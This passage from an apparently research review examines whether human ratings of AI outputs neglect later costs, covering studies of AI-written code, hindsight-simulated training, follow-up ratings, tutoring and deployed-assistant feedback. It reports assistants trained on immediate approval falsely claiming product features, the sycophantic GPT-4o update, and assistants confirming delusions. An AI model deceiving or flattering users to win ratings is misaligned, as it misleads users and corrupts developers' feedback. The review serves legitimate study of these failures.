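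Warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, so they rise as the project grows. When the researchers controlled for the amount of code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. Most of the increase therefore came from accepting more code rather than worse code.

Increases in warnings and complexity also explain only part of why the gain in speed disappeared. Projects did add less code after these increases, but the researchers calculate that complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's effect on speed. The actual increases were far smaller. They think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a long solution counts for more than a short one that does the same job.

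Reviewers could have foreseen much of this, since anyone could have run the checking program on a change the day it arrived and counted the warnings. The total is harder to see from a single review. Twenty changes that each add 1.3% to a project's warnings add about 30% together, and a reviewer might reasonably consider each one too small to mention. The project can then end up with a burden that nobody would have accepted all at once, even if the reviewer was neither impatient nor mistaken about any of the changes.

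Some of that burden may have been worth accepting. This kind of checking, called static analysis, produces false alarms, and a project that ships a useful feature may be better off even with more warnings. He and colleagues did not measure how much work it later took to fix the warnings.

### How long merged AI code survives

Other researchers have measured how soon someone changes AI-written code after a project merges it. Early concern came from GitClear, a code-analysis company, which examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that the share reverted or updated within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread. The trend covers all code, so it does not show that people were changing the AI-written lines.

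Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) directly compared AI and human code in *Will It Survive?*. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests, some by AI agents and some by people, in 215 open-source projects. They followed each line for at least five months, until the end of 2025. Their main result is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely AI and human lines are to be changed at any given moment. A ratio above 1 would mean people change AI code sooner.

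The ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so AI code lasted somewhat longer. The difference came from assistants that a developer directs, mainly Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, for which the ratio was 0.76. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the ratio was 0.95, which is not distinguishable from 1.

These ratios give every pull request the same weight. When every line counts equally instead, neither difference is significant. Rahman and colleagues use an invented project to show how much this choice can matter. One pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code changed is 91% when counted by line and 1% when counted by pull request.

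The reasons for changes were also similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to AI code and 32.5% of those to human code. The researchers warn that a careless method can create a false difference in these reasons. For example, searching for "auth" to find security changes also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that often credits an AI assistant.

Other teams have reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues checked code after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human code stayed intact more often than code from any of five AI agents, though the differences were small. Xia and Miller found that people replaced AI and human lines at similar rates, but that AI lines received about 49% more bug fixes. Kraishan found that some agents' code changed less than human code, while other agents' code changed about as much.

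Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed their own data in 88 ways to see whether such disagreements come from the code or the methods. In almost all of these analyses, code from the supervised assistants lasted longer than human code, or about as long. The result for Devin depended on the method. When the analysis compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project. Once the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed the difference, about as many as when they randomly shuffled the labels for AI and human code.

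Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data. They too found no significant overall difference in survival, but whether AI code received more bug fixes depended on how they classified the reasons for changes. It is therefore uncertain whether AI code gets more repairs, and the evidence that people quickly discard it is weak.

Survival is also a rough measure of how much work code causes later, because people change good code to add features and leave bad code alone when they are afraid to change it. If the developer's colleague supported the new file format by adding a fifth copy of the parsing rules, the first four would count as having survived.

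Comparing AI code with human code also can't show whether reviewers overlook most of the later problems in all the code they approve. If they do, AI and human code would survive equally well, and the result would look reassuring. An assistant's training depends on how raters choose between two AI outputs, but none of these studies compares accepted code with the AI-written alternatives that reviewers rejected.

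### Could reviewers have known?

Reviewers catch some problems. According to Rahman and colleagues, a study of 33,000 pull requests by AI agents found that rejected ones tended to be larger and failed automatic checks more often. Reviewers can see both signs on the day of the review. Later changes are harder to predict from the code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict, at the time of merging, which files containing AI code people would later change. They scored each model by how often it ranked a file that people later changed above one they didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

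A model that used the code itself scored 0.70, while a simpler one that used only the file's size and recent changes scored 0.78. The parts of the code that the first model relied on did not indicate which lines people later changed. Predicting when a change would come was even harder. The best model scored 0.31 when choosing among four periods, ranging from less than a day to more than a month, and guessing would score 0.25.

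A maintainer who knows that a file changes every week therefore has useful information that a hired annotator, who usually sees only the code, lacks. An experienced reviewer might still notice things these models missed. The models also predicted only whether a change would happen, not how much work it would take. But if the code contains only weak signs of later changes, many raters will give those changes too little weight because they can't foresee them, even if they are patient.

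Among the lines in this study that people changed, the median time from merging to change was about 40 days, close to the eight weeks in the import module example. Over such a delay, both the laboratory values of β and the Greek survey's discount rates imply that a reviewer would give a known later problem at most modestly less weight.

The remaining possibility is that reviewers expect someone else to do the work. Sawada and colleagues found that human developers do about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI agents created. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent usually makes the follow-up fixes, but they only looked at fixes within 30 days. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that people made most of the changes under every counting method it used. None of these figures shows whether the person who approved the code later had to change it.

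Project histories often record who approved a piece of code and who later maintained it, so researchers could compare reviewers who usually maintain the files they approve with reviewers who rarely do. If the first group rejected more code of the kind that later needed repairs, that would suggest the second group had been leaving the repair work to others. But maintainers also know their files better, so the researchers would have to compare reviewers with similar knowledge of the code.

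## Studies that rate the same work at delivery and again later

Project histories show what happened to accepted code, but they rarely record the reviewer's later opinion of it. Some studies outside software follow work from a first judgement to a later one. In two of them, people rated the same AI conversation twice, a few minutes apart in one study and about two days apart in the other. The rest compare an early impression or result with a later one, such as an exam mark.

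### Professors and their students' later courses

University students usually rate a professor before they take the courses that build on hers, much as someone might rate code at delivery. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used data on 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy from 2000 to 2007. Students there cannot choose their professors in compulsory courses, which include introductory calculus and nine later courses in mathematics, physics and engineering that require it.

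The registrar spreads women and recruited male athletes evenly across classes, but otherwise assigns students at random. Carrell and West ran 160 tests of whether the calculus classes were random with respect to ability, and only 4 suggested they weren't, about half as many as chance would produce. All calculus professors teach the same syllabus and give the same exam. One professor marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2, so a lenient professor can't raise just her own students' marks.

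Carrell and West estimated how much each professor raised her students' marks in calculus and in the later courses. Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation above average on either measure raised the relevant marks by about 5% of a standard deviation. But the professors who did well on one measure were not the ones who did well on the other. Students tended to give higher ratings to professors who raised calculus marks (rank correlation 0.36) and lower ratings to those who raised later marks (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

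The conflict is probably weaker than the −0.31 suggests. In the main statistical model, a professor's effects on calculus marks and on later marks have a correlation of only about −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet Carrell and West's rankings of individual professors on the two effects, which use estimates smoothed to reduce noise, had a correlation of −0.68. Chance differences between classes push calculus marks and later marks in the same direction, and smoothing that allows for this can make the two effects look more opposed than they are. If ratings were linked to later marks only through calculus marks, their correlation with later marks would be 0.36 × −0.68, or about −0.24, which is most of the −0.31. It is safer to conclude that high ratings did not identify the professors who prepared students best than that students penalised those professors.

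Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus but worse later. Carrell and West suggest that these professors may teach more closely to the exam, which all professors see in advance. Students with disappointing calculus marks may also have worked harder afterwards, which would mean the teaching explains less of the later results.

Students take the later courses themselves, so they had no reason to ignore bad preparation as somebody else's problem. Discounting is also unlikely to explain at least one of the results. The evaluation form asked students how much they had learned, which doesn't require weighing later consequences, yet their answers were linked with calculus marks and later marks in the same way as their answers to the other questions. Students seem not to have recognised which teaching would help them later, although some may have given a professor they liked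 high scores on everything.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

A gap between ratings and exam marks is hard to interpret because they are different kinds of measurement. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected the same kind of rating before and after people learned the outcome. RLHS, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is a variant of RLHF in which judges see a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

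The method uses two values for a conversation with an assistant. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects when the conversation ends, averaged over the outcomes she thinks possible. The hindsight value is the benefit averaged over the outcomes predicted by a separate simulator, called a world model.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the assistant falsely tells her that the cheapest one is 8K. A suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If she is 90% sure the assistant is right, the foresight value of buying the cheapest one is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the world model has the real specifications, the hindsight value is −1.

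The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the customer more confident, whether or not the television is suitable, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value because the world model's assessment of suitability doesn't use the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the assessment is wrong, since what the assistant tells the customer doesn't affect the world model's errors.

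Both definitions add up later benefits using the same discount factor, γ, so the gap between the two values comes entirely from what the user believes. A user with severe present bias but accurate beliefs would therefore show no gap.

A hindsight rating also covers only what has happened by the time someone gives it. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two assistants by at most

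γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst reward possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. For the import module, a hindsight rating after four weeks would still miss the repair in week eight.

### Training on simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated online shop. A customer with one requirement, such as 8K resolution, chooses among three products. She has to ask the assistant about prices and features, and the assistant's list leaves some of these unspecified. She then buys one product or nothing.

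The researchers scored each decision on what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the buyer paid. In one scenario, the two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The training used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people to play the customer, decide what to buy and compare the service at two shops. For each task, the researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In one version the simulated customer judged the shops on the conversations alone, while in the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

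Training on immediate judgements raised customers' satisfaction with the assistant but made it less useful to them. For Llama-2-7B, one of the two models trained, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility averaged −0.71, much worse than if customers had bought nothing. Assistants trained this way claimed features that the products lacked. When the same model was trained on judgements made after the simulated outcome, its true utility was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes. Immediate judgements also lowered true utility in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

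Training can evidently go wrong in this way even when the rater is not impatient. The simulated customer was only missing information. She had no delay to discount, since a television either has 8K resolution when she buys it or does not.

In the formula for the weight a rater gives a later cost, the proportion she foresees was fixed, but here training reduced it. Although an assistant has no obvious way to change a rater's β, it can hide a fault, and immediate ratings reward this. If an assistant learned to describe the import module as free of duplication, fewer developers would look for the copied parsing rules. The developers' ratings would rise even though the code was no better and they were no less patient.

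Simulated hindsight could also miss an assistant's omissions. In one example, the assistant recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks without mentioning a $770 one that also had them. The simulated customer learned only about the dishwasher it had bought, so it could not notice the omission. A team that revisits accepted code has the same problem, because it never finds out how the rejected version would have turned out.

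### Two ratings within five minutes

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to use the assistants, each in a single shopping scenario. Half used an assistant trained on immediate judgements, and half used one trained on judgements made after a simulated outcome. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

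| Judgements used in training | Rating at delivery | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

At delivery, people rated the two assistants almost the same. The difference of 0.05 is well within chance, given about 100 people in each group and standard deviations near 1. A company with only ratings like these, such as thumbs-up data from a deployed assistant, would have no reason to choose the better assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate judgements, people's first ratings were also not significantly associated with the true utility of their decisions.

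The large fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is not evidence of discounting. Half the participants finished the study in under five minutes, so the two ratings were at most minutes apart. No participant received a television or lost money on a bad choice. The important change between the ratings was that buyers learned a fact about the product, and a perfectly patient participant would have lowered her rating just as much in response.

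The other assistant's ratings hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that people lowered their ratings simply because they were asked twice. However, most of its buyers presumably received good news, which may have offset such an effect. People who bought nothing would be a better comparison because they rated the service twice and learned nothing in between.

Participants also couldn't inspect the television, and the assistant had misled many of them about it. In the parsing example, raters could find the duplicated rules by reading the code. The fall of about one point therefore reflects how misleading this assistant had become more than how little raters usually foresee.

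To check whether the language model was a reasonable substitute for people, the researchers ran a separate study in which 30 people compared each of ten pairs of shops. The majority agreed with the model on all ten. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of only about 70%. The check covered preferences between shops and purchases, so it does not show that the model would imitate people's impatience in a task with real delays.

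### A second rating two days later

Outside a simulation, it is hard to know when to ask people for a second rating. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to address this. When a user talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks her to rate the conversation. If she later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the conversation again and asks for new ratings. For example, a hotel confirmation might lead her to reconsider advice about where to stay.

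Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, most of them about homework, and participants rated 71 of these twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how their ratings changed on a five-point scale.

| Question | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
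| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

All five changes are unfavourable to the assistants, but only the fall in trust is statistically significant. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The fall in trust would not remain significant after the standard correction for five tests. Participants also rated helpfulness, the question closest to an overall judgement, but the published comparison does not include it.

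The tests seem to use very few observations, given their p-values. All 29 changes in clarity were downward. If those changes were independent, the p-value would be far below one in a million, not .068. The usual approximation for this test gives .068 when only four observations change and all four fall. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do not state what they counted as one observation, but they may have averaged each person's ratings first. That would be sensible, since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it would also mean that the whole fall in clarity came from four people.

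The study also doesn't control for the passage of time. People forget details, their moods change, and they may become stricter after answering the same questions repeatedly. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with her. Ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale also have more room to fall than to rise. The researchers could estimate these effects by collecting some second ratings after two days in cases where no related email had arrived.

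An email can also share a conversation's vocabulary without showing that anyone acted on the advice. The interviews are more informative about consequences. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and was disappointed with the meal, although BITE had not recorded that conversation. A third raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

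These people all changed their minds because they had learned something. None of them said they had known about a problem from the start but cared less about it because it lay in the future. This is weak evidence against discounting, since people may not notice their own impatience, but it is consistent with their having failed to foresee the problems.

A delay of 44 hours is in principle long enough for present bias to affect the ratings. But as with any hindsight rating, a drop could equally come from what the person learned in the meantime.

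### Following advice for two or three weeks

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute followed more people for longer and included a control group. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. The control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Participants reported their mood and wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them returned.

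By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which suggests that people sometimes counted fairly casual suggestions as advice. Even when the recommended action was time-consuming, consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had done it.

Luettgau and colleagues found that receiving personal advice temporarily lowered people's wellbeing, but they found no difference from the control group at the follow-up. The early measure was less favourable than the later one, the opposite of what happened with the misleading shopping assistant. Discussing an illness or a difficult relationship is probably less pleasant than discussing a hobby, so a person who rated the assistant by how she felt at the end of the conversation might mark it down for a feeling that soon passed.

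The trial doesn't show whether people came to regret the advice, because they rated the conversation only straight afterwards. The follow-up measured their wellbeing and whether they had followed the advice. General wellbeing depends on many other things in a person's life, so one 20-minute conversation would need a large effect to be detectable. The average effect could also be zero if the advice helped some people and harmed others. The researchers blocked potentially harmful replies, about 0.09% of the total, so the trial provides little evidence about the consequences of bad advice.

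One part of the experiment comes closer to testing the effect of following the advice. For a random half of the people who received advice, the assistant had access to personal details they had provided. Of these people, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others, and they also reported higher wellbeing. But the extra advice-following is unlikely to explain the difference in wellbeing. Only about 4 people in 100 followed the advice because of the personalisation, so each of them would need a gain about 24 times the average difference between the groups. People may have preferred talking to an assistant that knew something about them.

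People notice some weaknesses in advice when they receive it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. People can spot a poor justification immediately, but well-argued advice, such as advice to change jobs, can still turn out badly.

Some harms may appear only after repeated conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked to AI for a month. Those who discussed emotional issues ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A single conversation had no such effect. If the harm only builds up with repetition, even a rater who correctly predicted the effect of each conversation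 would have almost no reason to lower any single rating.

### Practising with AI and taking the exam without it

A school exam is a clearer later outcome than general wellbeing. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish school took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

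The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which included material from teachers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* explains that GPT Tutor gave hints instead of direct answers.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an account of the same experiment, reports that students did 48% better than the control group in practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this drop. If the control group had scored 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, GPT Base users would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam.

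Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", relying on it during practice instead of learning to solve the problems. A student who judged the tool by her practice results would think well of it while it was harming her own learning. But the exam results don't show whether she failed to notice that she was learning less, or noticed and preferred easier practice.

Present bias is less likely to be the full explanation, because GPT Tutor produced better practice results than GPT Base and did much less harm later. Even a student who cared only about today's marks should have chosen GPT Tutor. Present bias would favour GPT Base only if students also cared about effort, since working from a hint is harder than copying an answer. To separate present bias from a failure to foresee the harm, researchers could let students choose between the two tools and tell half of them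 about the 17% fall beforehand. If the warned students chose GPT Base less often, the others had probably not foreseen the harm. Students who knew about the harm would be showing present bias if they chose GPT Base for today but GPT Tutor for next month.

The experiment also tested only what students could do without help. Losing unaided skill may matter less to someone who will always have the assistant. A developer in that position might reasonably care more about whether the assistant can repair its own code than about whether she can still repair it herself.

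### What each design can detect

The studies differ in what changes between the early measurement and the later one, and this determines which causes they can detect.

| Study | What changes in between | Who would bear the later cost | What the design can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West | Students take more advanced courses | The students | Neglect of later learning, whether students discounted it or did not foresee it |
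| Liang and colleagues | Buyers learn whether the product is suitable | Nobody, because the purchase is imaginary | Missing information |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | About two days pass and a related email arrives | Usually the user | Any change of mind, including one caused only by the passage of time |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks pass | The user | Effects on general wellbeing, but not why a rating neglects them |
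| Bastani and colleagues | Students lose access to the AI | The students | Harm that practice results conceal, but not why students accept it |

None of these studies isolates the effect of discounting, and only the shopping study isolates the effect of missing information. None varies who bears the consequences, so they cannot show whether raters neglect consequences for other people.

A third rating would help. Researchers could first have someone maintain a copy of the import module to learn how much work the repair takes. The developer would rate the original code at delivery, again after being told how much work the repair takes but before starting it, and once more after doing it herself.

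Suppose having the code now is worth $1,200 to her, her β is 0.83, and she initially expects a $300 repair. She values the code at 1,200 − 0.83 × 300 = $951. When she learns that the repair will cost $1,000, her valuation drops to $370, and after the repair, when she counts the whole cost, it is $200. The $581 fall between the first two ratings is due to missing information, and the $170 fall between the last two is due to present bias. The second fall would mismeasure present bias if the repair felt worse or better than she had expected. The two-date comparison avoids that problem because she makes both choices before the repair.

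The researchers could also randomly assign the repair to the developer or a colleague, and tell the developer who will do it before her second rating. If developers with the same information about how much work the repair would take rated the code higher when a colleague had to do it, neither poor foresight nor impatience could explain the difference.

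## Feedback in deployed assistants and the models trained on it

Users of deployed assistants rate answers every day without being asked by researchers. Most of them wanted the output for themselves and will live with its consequences, so they have more reason than hired annotators to care about problems that appear later. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has examined which kinds of conversation its users approve of. OpenAI has explained what happened when it gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT.

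### Potential harm in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They consider a person disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects, which they call disempowerment potential. A doctor has this potential too, because she controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness, even if she never misuses her position.

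The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the assistant to tell right from wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
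| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so "mild" counts as close to "moderate".

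About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A first filter also removed purely technical exchanges. The study therefore provides little evidence about technical debt, and the import module with its duplicated parsing rules would have passed as harmless. The researchers don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, so they might not have counted the students who did worse in an exam after practising with GPT-4.

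### Approval before and after people act

Claude.ai users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in the same way. Of the ratings, 79.8% were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

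The researchers combined moderate and severe cases. In the December sample, severe cases made up about 16% of the combined group for reality distortion and 2% for action distortion. If the rated conversations had a similar mix, the result mostly reflects moderate cases, such as people who regularly asked Claude what they should do.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Approval of all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The proportion with disempowerment potential also grew, most sharply from about June 2025, so these conversations come disproportionately from months when approval was generally higher. If they all dated from June to October 2025, average approval in those months would put them about three percentage points above the baseline, even if users liked them no more than other conversations. The researchers saw consistent patterns across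 topics, but comparing ratings from the same month would be a better check.

Some users returned to a conversation after acting on it. The researchers call disempowerment "actualized" when the transcript contains signs that a user adopted a false belief or acted against her own values. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and complained that the words weren't really their own. Approval of conversations with actualized action distortion or value judgement distortion was substantially below the baseline.

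This resembles the drop from ratings at delivery to ratings in hindsight, but different people gave the two sets of ratings. The method also partly guarantees the result, because regret is one of the main signs of actualized distortion, and someone who has just blamed Claude for a disastrous message will probably click thumbs-down. A user who sent a drafted message and was happy with the outcome would probably not count as disempowered, while one who regretted it but never reopened the conversation would be missing from the data. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that regretful users disapprove, but not how many people come to regret an answer they had approved.

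The regret is also weak evidence about discounting. Many users regretted their messages almost immediately, so the downside came soon after the benefit. Some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. They may have suspected a problem and given it too little weight, or they may have trusted Claude more than themselves.

Actualized reality distortion had the opposite result, with approval above the baseline. These users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and some had lost money or damaged relationships by acting on them. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. A later rating would not correct this error, because the rater does not recognise the harm even after it has happened.

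### A wish to be told what to do

High approval of these conversations might not be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues suggest it could reflect "a robust human desire to defer." Someone tired of deciding may want an instruction, receive one, and be glad of it a month later. Action distortion potential measures how much people delegate, whether or not the advice turns out well, so approval of delegation is not by itself evidence that anyone has neglected a later harm.

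The two-date comparison could help identify present bias. Suppose a user says she wants Claude to help her think through her decisions next month, but to decide for her tonight. If her circumstances are otherwise the same, that reversal suggests present bias. If she wants Claude to decide for her on both dates, she has a stable wish to defer, which may or may not be good for her.

The researchers also tested whether topics became more popular in months when conversations about them had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. Both figures come from only about 14 monthly observations. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will also be strongly correlated. The share of rated conversations about software fell during this period while disempowerment potential rose overall, which could produce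 a negative correlation even if users had no preference.

### Testing the scorer itself

Thumbs-up ratings influence an assistant only if its developer trains on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, favoured disempowering answers, as users seemed to.

The researchers first had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a user inviting a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to make a decision for her. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each one ten times under instructions that encouraged such replies. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that drew the most disempowering replies. They then collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer supported disempowerment.

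The test used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result. For comparison, the researchers used two artificial selectors, one that avoided disempowering answers whenever it could and one that always chose them.

Suppose half the possible answers are disempowering and a selector picks one of four sampled answers (N = 4). A selector that picks a disempowering answer only when all four are disempowering will do so about 6% of the time. A selector that picks one whenever the sample contains one will do so about 94% of the time. If a reward model's scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the rate would be 50% for any N.

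Anthropic's reward model came close to this last case. Selecting answers by its scores did not substantially raise the rate of disempowering answers, although users' raw ratings would suggest a strong preference for them. It did not substantially lower the rate either, so the scores did not reliably penalize such answers.

One possible reason is that Anthropic trained this model to score answers on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, not just on whether users liked them. Judgements about honesty and harm could have offset any tendency that came from short-term approval. Another is that Sonnet 4.5 had presumably already had similar training, so the 32 answers may have differed too little to reveal a preference in the reward model's scores.

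The grading was also noisy. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different labels to answers with no obvious difference, and such random errors would hide a preference in either direction. In other cases, it labeled two answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". Sharma and colleagues think the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

One of their examples shows that the label can have little to do with deferred harm. A user with a report due has not eaten by one in the afternoon and asks the assistant to decide what she should do. Both answers tell her to eat, but one gives her a fixed plan and the other returns the decision to her, asking what sounds more doable. The reward model scored the plan 0.838 and the other answer −0.139. If the scores work like InstructGPT's, they predict that about 73% of people would prefer the plan. Those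 people might well be right, since it is hard to see how the plan would harm her a month later.

Despite these problems, this study is probably the closest evidence so far on whether a reward model learns to favour what wins short-term approval. Most other studies examine either the ratings or the finished assistant, while this one examines the reward model that connects them. The hindsight study also tracked how immediate judgements affected training, but those judgements came from a simulated customer.

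A reward model learns to reproduce any error that its raters consistently share, so there is a theoretical reason to expect it to inherit their present bias. Anthropic's test neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it doesn't show how much of the model's training data contained such an error. A more conclusive test would be to train two reward models from the same starting point, one on ratings given at delivery and the other on hindsight ratings of the same outputs. Any difference in the answers they selected would then come from when the ratings were given.

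### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed how it used thumbs-up data in an update to GPT-4o, which it began releasing in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

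The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the sycophancy worse.

This could happen without any change in users' behaviour. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 1.5 points higher on the thumbs signal. If training uses a weighted average of the two, it favours the frank answer when the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the weight and the flattering answer when it has more. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation has the same form. The same mechanism would also fit Anthropic's results, in which users seemed to like potentially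 disempowering conversations but a reward model with broader training showed no strong preference for them.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage, and the results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

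OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to April 29, puts more emphasis on time. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to revise how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction or over what period.

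The second account, published on May 2, mostly describes changes to testing. OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users' ratings looked good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. The list of planned improvements does not mention long-term satisfaction.

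The episode is good evidence that users' immediate approval of an answer can mislead a developer, but weak evidence of present bias. Praise may be pleasant once and irritating by the tenth time, and a rating of one answer cannot capture annoyance that comes from repetition. Some users may also have believed the praise, in which case they had no later harm in mind to discount. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed.

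### How people rate flattering answers

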